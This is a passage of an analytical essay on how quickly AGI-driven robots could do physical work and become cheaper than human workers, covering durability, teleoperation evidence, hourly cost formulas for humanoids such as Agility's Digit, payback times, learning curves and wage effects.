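Lee worries more that robots capable of the work won't last. In Cotra and Lee, he compares a million-dollar prototype, which runs for an hour or two and needs repairs after a few days, with a human body, which can work for decades and heals when cut. He also considers energy use a disadvantage of robots.

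Current humanoids give him plenty of examples. A year or two ago, Unitree's G1 could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for about five minutes before it needed half an hour or more to cool down. An industry analyst quoted by Understanding AI says it now works for 5 to 15 minutes for every 10 minutes of rest. After thousands of steps, some of Agility Robotics' robots began to fall over whenever they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had been flexing, so crouching pulled a cable loose and standing up pushed it back in.

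Overheating and weakness look fixable. Manufacturers already sell industrial arms that lift 2,300 kg and sealed versions that work in foundries, while today's humanoids are light and cheap partly because their makers want to sell them for homes. An AGI would have more trouble speeding up the discovery of hidden faults. It might diagnose a loose cable in minutes, but someone would still have to make a robot take thousands of steps before the fault appeared.

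Durability affects the cost of robot work more than it affects the capability delay. A robot that breaks down every week can still do the job if cost doesn't matter. Lee himself thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, though the world's machines might first need bigger knobs.

### The teleoperation test

Online discussion of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast included an argument that existing robot bodies aren't good enough to do most human jobs. Plenty of intelligent people around the world would operate a robot for a dollar an hour, so if the bodies were good enough, companies would already be hiring those people. Teleoperated robots would then be everywhere, but they are rare.

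Binder argues that teleoperated robots are rare because remote control has been worth paying for only where a person couldn't be present, such as near radioactive material. Anywhere else, the employer would be paying for a robot and an operator to replace one worker. This explanation is convincing within one country but less so across borders. Suppose a local worker costs $30 an hour and a remote operator costs $2. If the operator works at full speed, the employer saves $56,000 over a 2,000-hour year, easily enough to buy a $20,000 humanoid. At a tenth of human speed, the employer needs ten operators and ten robots to replace the worker, and the saving falls to $2,000 a year per robot. The rarity of teleoperated labour is therefore good evidence that today's robots are slow or unreliable under remote control.

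When a person operating a robot remotely fails at a task, the cause could be the remote connection rather than the robot's body, because operators usually see through cameras and feel very little. In *SAPS* (2026), 13 people controlled a real robot, both unaided and with an AI model that adjusted their commands. They succeeded more often with the model's help. The robot was the same in both cases, so it could do more than unaided teleoperation had shown. Companies also have little reason to build strong general-purpose bodies before there is an AI good enough to run them.

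Some teleoperated labour already exists. In Tokyo, robots restock convenience stores while about 60 people in Manila monitor them and step in about 4% of the time, according to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*. The operators earn $250 to $315 a month, which is less than $2 an hour for full-time work. A report excerpted by Human Progress says the robots work in the back rooms of more than 300 stores, and operators put on headsets to recover dropped cans. In November 2026, International Business Times' *Robots Are Taking Over Some Human Jobs* reported that a San Francisco startup, Aktoria Robotics, was offering companies remote operators for tasks their robots can't manage. But these operators mostly step in when autonomous robots fail. A better test would be a person doing a whole shift of varied work through a robot.

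### The work that is left over

The last premise concerns the few percent of tasks that Binder guesses today's robots couldn't do even with AGI. Prefabrication can remove some of them. Manufacturers already ship complete, tested power rooms, which moves fiddly wiring from a cramped site to a factory. Designers could also add guide pins and connectors made for machines to new equipment, so that robots wouldn't have to align parts by feel.

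People would do the remaining tasks. Using the reasoning from his construction example, Binder calculates that if one task in 20 still needed a person, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

Lee objects that the leftover work is scattered across places such as mines, logging sites, telephone poles and crawl spaces (Cotra and Lee). If robots do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be there for the other 1%, and may have little to do for much of the day. Binder's calculation assumes that workers freed by automation can get to where the work is and know how to do it.

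AI could help with the know-how. In *Teleoperated Humans*, Kaufman (2026) expects AI to affect physical work in the near future mainly by telling people what to do, as satellite navigation already does for drivers. Lee agrees that an AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces, possibly a decade or more before robots could do everything cost-effectively. This wouldn't bring anyone to the mine in Chile, but AI could direct the workers already there. Scattered tasks would probably reduce the number of people automation frees, and so limit production growth without stopping it.

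### Designing robots and building enough of them

Binder expects the delay from designing capable robots to overlap with the delay from manufacturing enough of them. Companies would build a range of robots and put them to work, and the AGI running them would report what went wrong and help design better ones. Manufacturing would take several years anyway, so the design work would add little to the total delay.

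This is a good argument about when the economy would start growing rapidly, but a weaker one about the capability delay. If it takes three years of redesign before any robot can rewire an old house, the capability delay for that task is three years, even if factories keep making other robots in the meantime. The overlap is also risky, because if a fault like Agility's turned up after a company had shipped 100,000 robots, the company would have to repair or replace them while trying to expand production.

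### How to tell a body problem from a controller problem

The simplest way to test whether the controller is limiting a robot is to change it and keep everything else the same. *Teleopit* (2026) shows how to do this with a humanoid. A person operates the robot first, and then a trained model takes over at the same point in the control system. If only the person succeeds, the model is the problem. If both fail, researchers could give the operator force feedback, or have a person try the task directly, holding the robot's gripper like a pair of tongs.

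| What to watch | Sign of a controller problem | Sign of a body problem |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI models on the same robot | Success keeps rising | Success levels off, with the same objects slipping |
| Better touch sensors, once the AI has learned to use them | Little improvement | A large improvement |
| A hand built with no limit on cost | Still clumsy under AI control | Far more skilful than today's hands |
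| Stoppages during long shifts | Mostly confusion about what to do | Mostly heat, wear and loose parts |
| Remote operators with good force feedback | Close to a worker's normal speed | Still several times slower |

Cotra suggests asking whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the knowledge already exists, and the remaining obstacles are high production costs and too few buyers. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they cost and how easy they are to repair.

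So far, only the test with stronger models has produced much data. The results favour the controller explanation, though mostly on easy tabletop tasks. The grasping failures that Du and colleagues found fit either explanation, since they could come from a badly aimed grip or from a finger that can't feel an object slipping. If robots with the same grippers still drop the same objects when run by the next few models, Brooks's explanation will look much stronger.

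## What an hour of robot work costs

The capability delay is measured without regard to cost, which an employer choosing between a robot and a worker has to consider. Figures published in 2026 for an hour of a humanoid's work range from 25 cents to 51 dollars. Some are for robots that customers can order now, and others are for robots that may be on sale in 2035. Some leave out the purchase price, and almost all are based on the assumption that a robot gets as much done in an hour as a person.

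### The formula

The fairest unit for comparing robots with workers is the human-equivalent hour, which is however much robot time it takes to produce what a typical worker produces in one hour. Its cost is:

cost per human-equivalent hour = [P(1/L + m)/H + S + E] / q

- P is the installed price, meaning the robot plus the work of fitting it into the site (integration).
- L is the robot's life in years, so P/L is the part of the price that each year of use has to cover.
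- m is yearly maintenance as a share of P. Yearly software fees can go here too.
- H is the number of hours the robot works in a year.
- S is the hourly cost of human supervision and AI computing.
- E is the hourly cost of electricity.
- q is the robot's output per hour relative to a worker's, so a robot at half human speed has a q of 0.5.

Suppose a robot costs $50,000 installed, lasts five years, needs 10% of its price in maintenance each year and works 2,000 hours a year. The machine and its upkeep cost $15,000 a year, or $7.50 an hour. Supervision at $2 an hour and electricity at 10 cents an hour bring the total to $9.60. If the robot works at half human speed (q = 0.5), a human-equivalent hour costs $19.20. The formula also divides supervision by q because someone has to watch a slow robot for longer.

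Electricity adds little to the hourly cost of a robot. In his newsletter General Robots, Holson estimates that a humanoid uses roughly 500 watts, which costs less than 8 cents an hour at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. Each of the other terms can change the hourly cost by a factor of two or more.

### Where 51 dollars and 2 dollars come from

The 51-dollar figure is for Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics that moves plastic bins around warehouses. Agility gave prices for the next model, Digit v5, in its filing for the merger that took it onto the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) lists two options. A customer can lease the robot for about $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, plus $25,000 for deployment. Or the customer can buy it for about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000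 a year for software and maintenance. Agility assumes the robot will last five years.

*A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026) gives the hourly cost of leasing a robot. The monthly fees come to $102,000 a year, and the deployment fee adds $5,000 a year when spread over five years. If the robot works one shift, 40 hours a week, it works 2,080 hours a year and costs $51 an hour. If it works two ten-hour shifts a day, six days a week, it works 6,240 hours a year and costs $17 an hour. For comparison, Agility puts the full cost of a human worker, including benefits, at $30.50 an hour. The leased robot costs less than that only if it works about 68 hours a week or more.

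Buying is cheaper if the robot lasts. With P at $220,000, L at five years and m at about 16%, the formula gives $80,000 a year, or $38 an hour on one shift and $13 on the longer schedule. The formula leaves out interest. In *Agility Robotics*, a venture investor's reading of the filing, Sankar (2026) assumes a lender would charge Agility 12%. A customer who borrowed the $220,000 at that rate and repaid it over five years would pay about $17,000 more a year, or $8 more an hour on one shift.

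These are a seller's planning figures, and Agility sold only $1.8 million of goods and services in 2025. Sankar found some evidence that customers will pay this much. One customer bought five robots at $210,000 each, though it was also an investor in Agility. Another has ordered 1,000 robots for three years at about $100,000 per robot per year. That order depends on Agility meeting milestones, and the customer receives warrants (rights to buy Agility shares) as the robots are deployed, which lowers the real price.

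The 2-dollar figure comes from *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by the management consultancy Roland Berger. It is a projection for an advanced humanoid costing $20,000 to $30,000, the study's price range for 2035. The study doesn't break the figure down. Its press release, *Labor for 2 dollars per hour* (2026), describes it as "running costs" that humanoids could reach in the future.

In *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, an opinion article co-written with a venture investor, Minevich (2026) says the $2 covers energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance but not the machine. Rojas also says it excludes the purchase, but lists depreciation among the costs it includes. The figure can't exclude the purchase and include depreciation, because depreciation is the purchase price spread over the machine's life.

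| Term | Roland Berger's $2 | Agility's lease at $51 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine (P/L) | Left out, according to Minevich | Included in the fees |
| Maintenance and software (m) | Included | Included in the fees |
| Hours per year (H) | Not stated | 2,080 |
| Supervision (S) | Not stated | Left out |
| Electricity (E) | Included | Left out |
| Output relative to a worker (q) | Not stated | Assumed to be 1 |

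Roland Berger's figure leaves out the price of the machine, but including it would still leave a large gap. Over five years, a $25,000 robot costs $2.40 an hour on one 40-hour shift a week, or 80 cents an hour at 120 hours a week. Adding that to Roland Berger's figure gives between $2.80 and $4.40, which is still less than a tenth of $51. Removing the machine from Digit's purchase terms doesn't close the gap either, since software and maintenance alone cost $17 an hour on one shift. Most of the gap comes from comparing a robot that Agility is taking orders for with a hypothetical one that costs about a ninth as much and needs far less upkeep.

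Roland Berger's upkeep estimate may be too low. Its study found that advanced robot hands currently last less than a year in heavy use. It expects a robot's hands to cost about $1,400 in 2035, so replacing them every year would add about 70 cents an hour for a robot working one shift a day.

The third figure, "more than $35" an hour, is Minevich's summary of reports on early industrial deployments. He doesn't itemise it, but it is believable, since a purchased Digit would cost $35 an hour if it worked 44 hours a week. He also cites a JPMorgan estimate of $10 to $12 an hour. A $90,000 robot working 2,000 hours a year for five years would cost about that much, at $9 an hour for the hardware and up to $3 for maintenance and other expenses.

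### How much a robot gets done in an hour

JPMorgan also estimates, according to Minevich, that it takes about two humanoids to match one worker. That makes q about 0.5 and doubles every figure that assumed human speed. A leased Digit would then cost $103 per human-equivalent hour on one shift and $34 at 120 hours a week, the schedule Agility prefers. Both are more than Agility's figure of $30.50 an hour for a human worker.

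Nobody outside Agility and its customers can check this for Digit. Rojas notes that the company hasn't published how many totes the robot moves per hour. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) reports that Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at one warehouse in Georgia, but we can't calculate an hourly rate without knowing how many hours it worked there.

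Better figures exist for a postal sorting centre in Shenzhen, where six robots from Robotera pick parcels off a pile and put them on a conveyor. *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that the robots handled about 600 parcels an hour in the company's own tests but only about 100 at one point in the centre. The light there was dim, the parcels included soft bags and odd shapes, and the robots sometimes lost their connection or froze. After about six months of adjustments, they reached 1,200 an hour. The centre's human workers average just over 1,000, and the best reach about 1,200.

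In those six months, q rose from about 0.1 to slightly above 1. If nothing else changed, including the price of the robots, the cost of a human-equivalent hour fell by more than 90%. But engineers worked alongside the robots the whole time, collecting data by day and watching them at night. Their pay belongs in P as part of integration, and Robotera has published neither that cost nor the price of the robots. 虎嗅网 found no humanoid project anywhere that had published its costs, useful hours, human interventions and savings together.

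A humanoid that costs less than a worker can still be a worse choice than a simpler machine. Edwards (2026), in *Humanoids won’t scale on factory floors until costs drop*, says specialised parcel-sorting robots make 1,300 to nearly 3,000 picks an hour, compared with around 1,000 for the best humanoid demonstrations he knew of. Edwards has an interest in the comparison because he co-founded a company that sells parcel-handling systems, but Robotera's 1,200 picks an hour would still fall below his range for specialised robots.

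Holson's account, which dates from about 2024, is unusual in including both supervision and speed. He was working at the time for a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots rather than humanoids. His yearly bill for one humanoid looks like this:

| Item | Holson's assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | $60,000, lasting three years | $20,000 |
| Repairs | Two a year, each costing $1,000 plus $1,000 in lost income | $4,000 |
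| Remote supervision | One $50,000 operator for 50 robots | $1,000 |
| On-site supervision | A tenth of a $200,000 employee's time for 20 robots | $1,000 |
| Total | | $26,000 |

The robot works one eight-hour shift six days a week, or 2,496 hours a year, so each hour costs $10.40. A worker at $30 an hour would cost about $75,000 for the same hours, so the robot looks much cheaper.

Holson expects the robot to take three times as long as a person, which he considers optimistic for fiddly tasks. He also expects it to lose at least 15% of its time because it can't switch to other work when its main task runs out, whereas a warehouse picker might start folding boxes. Together these make q about 0.28 and raise the cost to $37 per human-equivalent hour, so the person is now cheaper.

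That result is sensitive to nearly every assumption. If the robot took twice as long as a person instead of three times as long, the cost would drop to about $25. If one remote operator could supervise only five robots, the cost would rise to $49. Edwards, like Holson, thinks one person can supervise 50 or more, as long as the robots ask for help only when something unusual happens.

Holson thought $60,000 was a very low guess for the price of a robot. An engineer at his company estimated $120,000 to $150,000 each, even for a production run of 10,000. At $120,000, a human-equivalent hour would cost $65. At $20,000, which 1X charges for NEO, it would cost $18, though a light home robot might not last three years in a warehouse.

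Holson also does not list AI computing as a separate cost. If a large model had to run continuously at $2 an hour, his slow robot would need $7 of computing to do what a worker does in an hour.

### Hours worked and years lasted

The lowest published figure is 25 cents an hour, from *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026) by RethinkX, a think tank that predicts rapid disruption from new technologies. It assumes a robot that costs $10,000 and works 22 hours a day for five years, or about 40,000 hours. RethinkX says that electricity and maintenance would add "modest amounts", but 10% maintenance and Holson's 500 watts would add 20 cents an hour, bringing the total to 45 cents.

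RethinkX also acknowledges that the result depends on the robot's lifespan, hours and reliability, and that early robots will be less reliable and wear out sooner. The table below shows how three of the estimates change when one assumption changes at a time, and then when all three assumptions change together. The baseline for Holson's estimate is a robot that works at human speed, without his deductions.

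| Robot | Original assumptions | One 40-hour shift a week | Half speed | Two-year life | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RethinkX's $10,000 robot | $0.25 | $0.96 | $0.50 | $0.62 | $4.81 |
| Digit, bought, at 120 hours a week | $12.80 | $38.50 | $25.60 | $23.40 | $140 |
| Holson's $60,000 robot | $10.40 | $12.50 | $20.80 | $14.40 | $34.60 |

The effects of the changes multiply, so a few optimistic assumptions that each seem minor can make an estimate ten or twenty times too low. But RethinkX's robot is still cheaper after all three changes than Digit is before any of them. If a robot costs $10,000, its labour is cheap almost regardless of the other assumptions, so the disagreement with RethinkX is mostly about whether a robot that can do the work will ever cost that little.

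The table also treats a robot's working hours and lifetime as independent, and they probably aren't. Holson expects a robot that works more hours a day to need more servicing and last fewer years. If wear depended only on hours worked, a second shift wouldn't reduce the hardware cost per hour, because the owner would have to replace the robot twice as soon. The second shift would still spread the yearly software fee over more hours.

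Agility assumes that a Digit will work 120 hours a week for five years, or about 31,000 hours, which is a real weakness in its figures. GeekWire reports that Digit can work up to 20 hours a day, so a 120-hour week means running it at that limit six days out of seven. By the time of the filing, all the Digits at customers' sites had together worked about 65,000 hours over nearly three years, roughly twice what Agility assumes for one robot. No single robot could have worked much more than 19,000 hours in that time, even on the 120-hour schedule.

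In Agility's accounts, Sankar found another reason for doubt. In 2025 the company wrote down its equipment by $2.8 million. That equipment was mostly robots working for customers, and it was worth $15.9 million at the end of the year. The filing doesn't explain the write-down, but Sankar suspects that Agility was retiring older robots before their five years were up.

With a lease, the seller bears most of the cost if a robot wears out early. Sankar estimates that each robot costs Agility $240,000 over five years: $150,000 for parts, $15,000 for delivery and installation, and $15,000 a year for service. The lease brings in $535,000 over the same period. If the robot lasted only two years, Agility would spend $195,000 and collect $229,000. That would leave very little for research and overheads, so Agility would probably have to raise the price.

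### Payback time

Buyers often ask how long a machine takes to earn back its price. The payback time is the installed price divided by what the robot saves in a year after running costs:

payback time in years = P / [H(qw − S − E) − mP]

Here w is the loaded wage, the employer's full hourly cost for the worker. The formula doesn't include the robot's lifespan, which is useful when nobody knows what that will be. A buyer only has to judge whether the robot will outlast the payback time, and by how much.

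Binder gives a very short payback period. If a $30,000 robot replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself after doing 1,000 hours of human work, which takes six weeks if it works around the clock. This assumes the robot does 168 hours of human work every week, which would otherwise take more than four full-time employees.

The next table starts from his case and makes it less favourable one step at a time. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

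| Change | Payback time |
|---|---|
| Binder's case: 168 hours a week, human speed, no running costs | 6 weeks |
| The robot works 120 hours a week | 8 weeks |
| It works at half human speed | 17 weeks |
| Repairs and supervision cost $6,000 a year, as in Holson's account | 18 weeks |
| It works one 40-hour shift a week | 62 weeks |
| It works at a third of human speed | 2 years |

Even a two-year payback period would be acceptable for a robot that lasted five years, but it would make a poor investment of one that might last only three. Binder's conclusion that robots would be worth buying therefore holds even under quite pessimistic assumptions about speed and uptime, provided the price is $30,000, which is his estimate for robots made in the same volumes as cars.

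Agility claims a payback time of about 1.1 years for Digit. According to 虎嗅网, the company divides the $200,000 price by a year of saved wages, at $30.50 an hour for 120 hours a week. That leaves out the deployment fee and the $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Including them raises the payback time to about 17 months, or 3.7 years if Digit works at half human speed. If it works at full speed but only for a single 40-hour shift each week, payback takes eight years, so a Digit that lasted five years would not pay for itself.

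Binder is describing a world with AGI, where it is more reasonable to assume that robots work at human speed than it is today. But better AI wouldn't necessarily give robots more hours of work. Sankar points out that a robot able to work 20 hours a day may end up in a warehouse that runs one shift in February. Roofers work in daylight and school cooks work around lunch, so the 40-hour week is the more realistic assumption for robots in those jobs.

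## When robots become cheaper than workers

A leased Digit working a single shift costs more than the warehouse worker it would replace, but both costs will change. Robots get cheaper as manufacturers build more of them, and AGI could raise or lower manual workers' pay. The cost-parity delay ends when the two costs are equal, so forecasting its length requires forecasting both.

### The learning curve

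Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. They waste less material, order parts in bulk and replace hand assembly with machines. A learning curve turns this into a rule: each time cumulative production doubles, the unit cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage, the learning rate. If the learning rate is r, then after n doublings:

cost = starting cost × (1 − r)^n

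In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd applies this to humanoids. He starts with production of perhaps 10,000 robots a year at about $100,000 each. He assumes a learning rate of 20%, the rate for solar power and near the middle of the 5 to 40% range he found for other industries. Ten doublings multiply production by about 1,000 and cut the cost to about $10,700 per robot, roughly what a car costs to make. Todd counts doublings of yearly rather than cumulative production, but the two double at the same pace when production grows at a constant rate.

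He then estimates the hourly cost of a robot that works around the clock for three years. The first column below applies his assumptions to the starting price.

| Cost per hour | $100,000 robot, now | $10,000 robot, after six years or more | $2,000 robot, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $3.80 | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Maintenance (a third of the price per year) | $3.80 | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Electricity | $0.03 | $0.03 | $0.03 |
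| AI computing | $10.00 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Total | $17.63 | $0.80 | $0.20 |

The $10 for computing is the price, using OpenAI's most expensive model at the time, of processing ten times as much text as a person can take in or produce in an hour. Todd expects algorithms to become about three times as efficient each year, which would bring the $10 down to about a cent in six years. This saving doesn't depend on anyone building robots, so even if the robot still cost $100,000, the total would fall to about $8 an hour within three years. But those years can only be counted from when a model is able to do the work, and the first one may cost more than $10 an hour to run.

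The $2,000 figure is much more speculative. Todd reasons that a humanoid contains about a tenth of the material in a car, so it might eventually cost a tenth as much, and he doubles the result in case the parts for fine movement stay expensive. But weight is a poor guide to price, since a laptop weighs about a thousandth as much as a car and sells for far more than a thousandth of the price.

Todd also assumes that the robot never stops and works as fast as a person. If it worked one 40-hour shift a week at half human speed, his $10,000 robot would cost about $6.50 per human-equivalent hour instead of 80 cents. That is still well below wages in rich countries.

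### How long the doublings take

On a learning curve, the time a price cut takes depends on how quickly cumulative production doubles. At a 20% learning rate, a fall from $100,000 to $20,000 takes 7.2 doublings, or about 150 times as many robots as manufacturers have built so far. Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid production has been doubling every six months, and production of all kinds of robot about every three years on average. The price cut would take 3.6 years at the humanoid pace and more than 21 years at the average pace for all robots.

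Neither pace is a reliable guide, because humanoid production is growing from a tiny base and the three-year average includes mature products such as robot vacuum cleaners. Denain and Rivière put more trust in the trend for four-legged robots, which companies already use for inspection and security. Production of four-legged robots doubles every ten months, and at that pace the price cut would take six years.

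The learning rate is just as uncertain as the doubling time:

| Learning rate | Doublings from $100,000 to $20,000 | Doubling every 6 months | Every 10 months | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.3 | 8 years | 13 years | 46 years |
| 20% | 7.2 | 3.6 years | 6 years | 22 years |
| 40% | 3.2 | 1.6 years | 2.6 years | 9 years |

At 5%, the bottom of Todd's range, the fall would take 31 doublings. Manufacturers would have to build trillions of robots first, so in practice volume alone would never bring the price down that far.

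Forethought looked for a learning rate for robots and found none it trusted. The investment firm ARK Invest reports that costs halve with every doubling, but doesn't publish its raw data. In other industries, costs take between one and ten doublings to halve, according to Forethought's sources. Todd's 20% implies about three doublings, which is a reasonable middle guess.

Applying a single learning rate to the whole robot also ignores that many of its parts are already mass-produced. Factories make about 7 billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them, so building robots would barely affect the price of a camera. If such parts account for $15,000 of a $100,000 robot and don't get any cheaper, everything else would have to fall from $85,000 to $5,000 for the robot to reach $20,000. That takes nearly 13 doublings instead of seven.

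### Goldman Sachs's two rates

Forethought also cites Goldman Sachs' *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024) for two yearly rates of decline in the cost of making a humanoid robot. The cost fell by 40% in one year, from a range of $50,000–$250,000 to $30,000–$150,000, while the bank's analysts had expected it to fall by 15–20% a year. If costs keep falling by 40% a year, a $100,000 robot will cost $20,000 in just over three years. At 15–20% a year, that will take seven to ten years.

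Both rates fit Todd's learning curve if production grows at different speeds. With a 20% learning rate, a 40% fall in a year requires 2.3 doublings, which is close to the recent pace for humanoids. The slower rates require one doubling or a little less. Costs may therefore stop falling by 40% a year once growth in humanoid production slows. Goldman Sachs attributes the 40% drop to cheaper components, more suppliers and better designs and manufacturing. Some of these gains are hard to repeat, since a company that has already found the cheapest supplier can't save by switching again.

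Prices since then seem to have fallen at least as fast, but they are hard to interpret. According to RethinkX, a leading manufacturer charged an average of about $85,000 per robot in 2023 and only about $25,000 two years later, a fall of 46% a year. But a company's average price also falls when it adds a smaller, simpler model. Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Unitree cut the starting price of its R1 from 39,900 yuan ($5,800) to 29,900 yuan. The R1 is only 1.23 metres tall and weighs less than 30 kg.

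Prices can also move differently from costs. The Chinese business outlet 每经网, in *宇树宣布大降价，开放现货销售！* (2026), reports that Unitree's gross margin rose from 44% in 2022 to 59% in the first nine months of 2025, so the company could cut prices without lowering its production costs. Other price cuts may come from sellers clearing unsold stock. The headline of 南方网's *人形机器人价格大降价* (2026) contrasts buyers who queued a year earlier to pay nearly a million yuan with clearance sales at 50,000 yuan a truckload.

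The manufacturer EngineAI says a general-purpose humanoid that can do practical tasks now costs less than 100,000 yuan (about $14,500), according to TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026). But "practical tasks" could mean very little, and cost parity depends on the price of a robot that can do the worker's job. That robot may need stronger joints and better hands than the robots that are now getting cheaper.

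### Which workers the robot has to undercut

According to Forethought, labourers in the United States earn $13 to $26 an hour before benefits and payroll taxes, and most of the world's workers earn far less. The table below shows the price at which a robot would cost the same as human labour, for workers at different hourly costs. It uses the robot from the earlier example, which works one shift at half human speed and needs $2 an hour of supervision. The last two columns assume a starting price of $100,000 and a 20% learning rate.

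| Worker's full hourly cost | Robot price at parity | Doublings needed | Doubling every 6 months | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $86,000 | 0.7 | 4 months | 2 years |
| $20 | $53,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 years | 9 years |
| $10 | $19,000 | 7.4 | 3.7 years | 22 years |
| $5 | $2,700 | 16 | 8 years | 49 years |
| $2 | None | – | – | – |

Even a free robot would cost more than the $2 worker, because supervision and electricity alone cost as much as a worker at $4.20 an hour. In poor countries, cheaper supervision could therefore help more than cheaper hardware. If AI supervised the robots for almost nothing, the robot's break-even price would rise to $16,000 against the $5 worker and $6,000 against the $2 worker.

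Low wages have held back automation before. In *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, Binder gives them as one reason people still make wire harnesses by hand.

Even within one country, an employer deciding whether to buy a robot compares its cost with that of the next hour of work it needs, rather than with the average wage. That hour may be overtime, a night shift or a job that nobody wants. Goldman Sachs expects customers to pay more for robots that do dangerous work. Employers will therefore buy some robots before they are cheaper than the average worker. But the people those robots replace will look for other manual jobs and hold wages down there, so the last workers may be harder to undercut than the first.

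### How AGI could change wages

An AI that does all remote work would leave many office workers looking for physical jobs. Forethought guesses that this could double the number of manual workers. If the competition cut the cost of a worker from $30 to $20 an hour, the example robot would need another 2.2 doublings to reach parity. That would take about a year at the fast pace and nearly seven years at the slow one. Some office workers would lack the fitness or licences for physical work.

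An investment boom would instead raise wages. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for construction workers and machinery, and thinks factories might employ more people while the boom lasts. If the cost of a worker rose to $45 an hour, the example robot would be worth buying at $136,000. But investors would also bid for motors and machine tools, and Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first. Goldman Sachs notes that some robot parts require high-precision grinding machines, which are scarce. A boom could therefore raise the price of robots as fast as it raises wages.

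AGI could also make the workers that robots compete with more productive. An AI could coach workers in real time, improve processes across whole factories and coordinate people on large projects, which Forethought calls AI-directed human labour. Forethought estimates that individual workers could become about twice as productive and organisations three times as productive. If the number of manual workers also doubled, physical output might grow about tenfold.

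Only the first of those gains clearly makes parity harder to reach. Better organisation would probably help robots too, and extra workers matter mainly through their effect on wages. But if directed workers produce twice as much per hour, a robot that used to work at half human speed would now work at a quarter of it. The example robot, priced at $50,000, would then cost $38 per human-equivalent hour instead of $19. Employers would probably have to share some of the gain with workers through higher pay. If pay rose by half while output doubled, each unit of human work would still cost 25% less.

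Forethought describes its analysis as rough, and the estimate that AI guidance could double workers' productivity looks optimistic. It is based on the gap between average workers and the best ones in the same firm. Some of that gap presumably reflects strength or years of practice, which an AI can't give workers by instructing them through an earpiece.

Economic models don't settle whether wages would rise or fall. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), modelled wages rise early in automation, while labour is still scarce relative to capital, and fall steeply once machines can replace workers at the margin. Trammell and Korinek find that even fully automated production could raise or lower wages, because labour would receive a shrinking share of rapidly growing output. The result depends on natural resources, returns to scale and the direction of technical change.

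In an example from *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), machines take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after 92. In between, labour keeps about half of all income. The gap is 80 years because the example assumes that the physical task needs ten million times as much computing as the cognitive one. If it needed only a hundred times as much, the gap would be 23 years.

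Robots may change wages, so a forecast of cost parity should state whether it uses today's wages or wages at the forecast date. If competition pushes pay down to the cost of a robot, robots may never be much cheaper than the people still working, even when they cost a tenth of what those people used to earn.

### Competition from simpler machines

Employers can replace workers with specialised machines instead of general-purpose robots. Specialised machines are often faster, but someone has to design and install them for each job. Binder notes that setting up an industrial arm for a job costs several times as much as the arm itself, which is why companies use arms mostly for repetitive, high-volume work.

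AGI could do much of that engineering, so it would make specialised machines cheaper as well. Suppose a specialised line costs $300,000 a year to own and run, and a general-purpose robot costs $19.20 per human-equivalent hour. The line is cheaper than the robots if it replaces more than about eight full-time workers. If AI halved the cost of the line, that threshold would fall to about four.

Simpler robots may take much of the remaining work. Many of the manufacturers in Goldman's notes, reproduced in Økonomisk Ugebrev's *Stor analyse fra Goldman*, currently prefer robots with a wheeled base and two- or three-fingered grippers. Goldman says this design can cover 70 to 90% of industrial applications. Simpler robots could therefore match the cost of factory workers well before humanoids do. Humanoids would get the varied jobs that other machines can't do, and their costs would fall more slowly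 because fewer would be sold.

### When automation is possible but not worth the money

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated how much of the technically possible automation firms would want to pay for. They studied computer vision, software that interprets images, and identified 414 tasks it might do in US businesses, such as checking products for faults. They asked people familiar with the tasks how accurate the software would have to be, then compared the cost of building and running each system over five years with the cost of the workers.

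"Beyond AI Exposure" estimates that only 23% of the pay for computer vision tasks was worth automating. In one example, a bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system could save at most about $14,000 a year, but a custom one would cost an estimated $1.8 million to build and $240,000 a year to maintain.

Sharing the cost of a system across firms raised the share of tasks worth automating much more than cheaper development did. Even with free data, free computing and a very small engineering team, the share rose only to 49%. It reached 88% if one system could do each task for the whole US economy. Svanberg and colleagues doubted this would happen soon, because suppliers would have to win over thousands of separate firms and gain access to their data.

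They also simulated falling costs and found that if systems became 50% cheaper every year from 2022, half of the work would be worth automating by 2026. If costs fell by 10% a year, less than half would be worth automating even in 2042. Costs have to fall exponentially for the share of work worth automating to rise steadily, so cost parity arrives at different times for different employers, even within one country.

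These figures are modeled estimates, not a count of what firms did. The 23% also doesn't apply directly to robots, because most of the cost of a vision system is engineering, which an AGI could do cheaply, whereas each additional robot needs its own motors. But general-purpose robots have an advantage in places like the bakery. A robot that can check the ingredients, load the oven and mop the floor spreads its price over many small tasks, none of which would justify buying a machine on its own.

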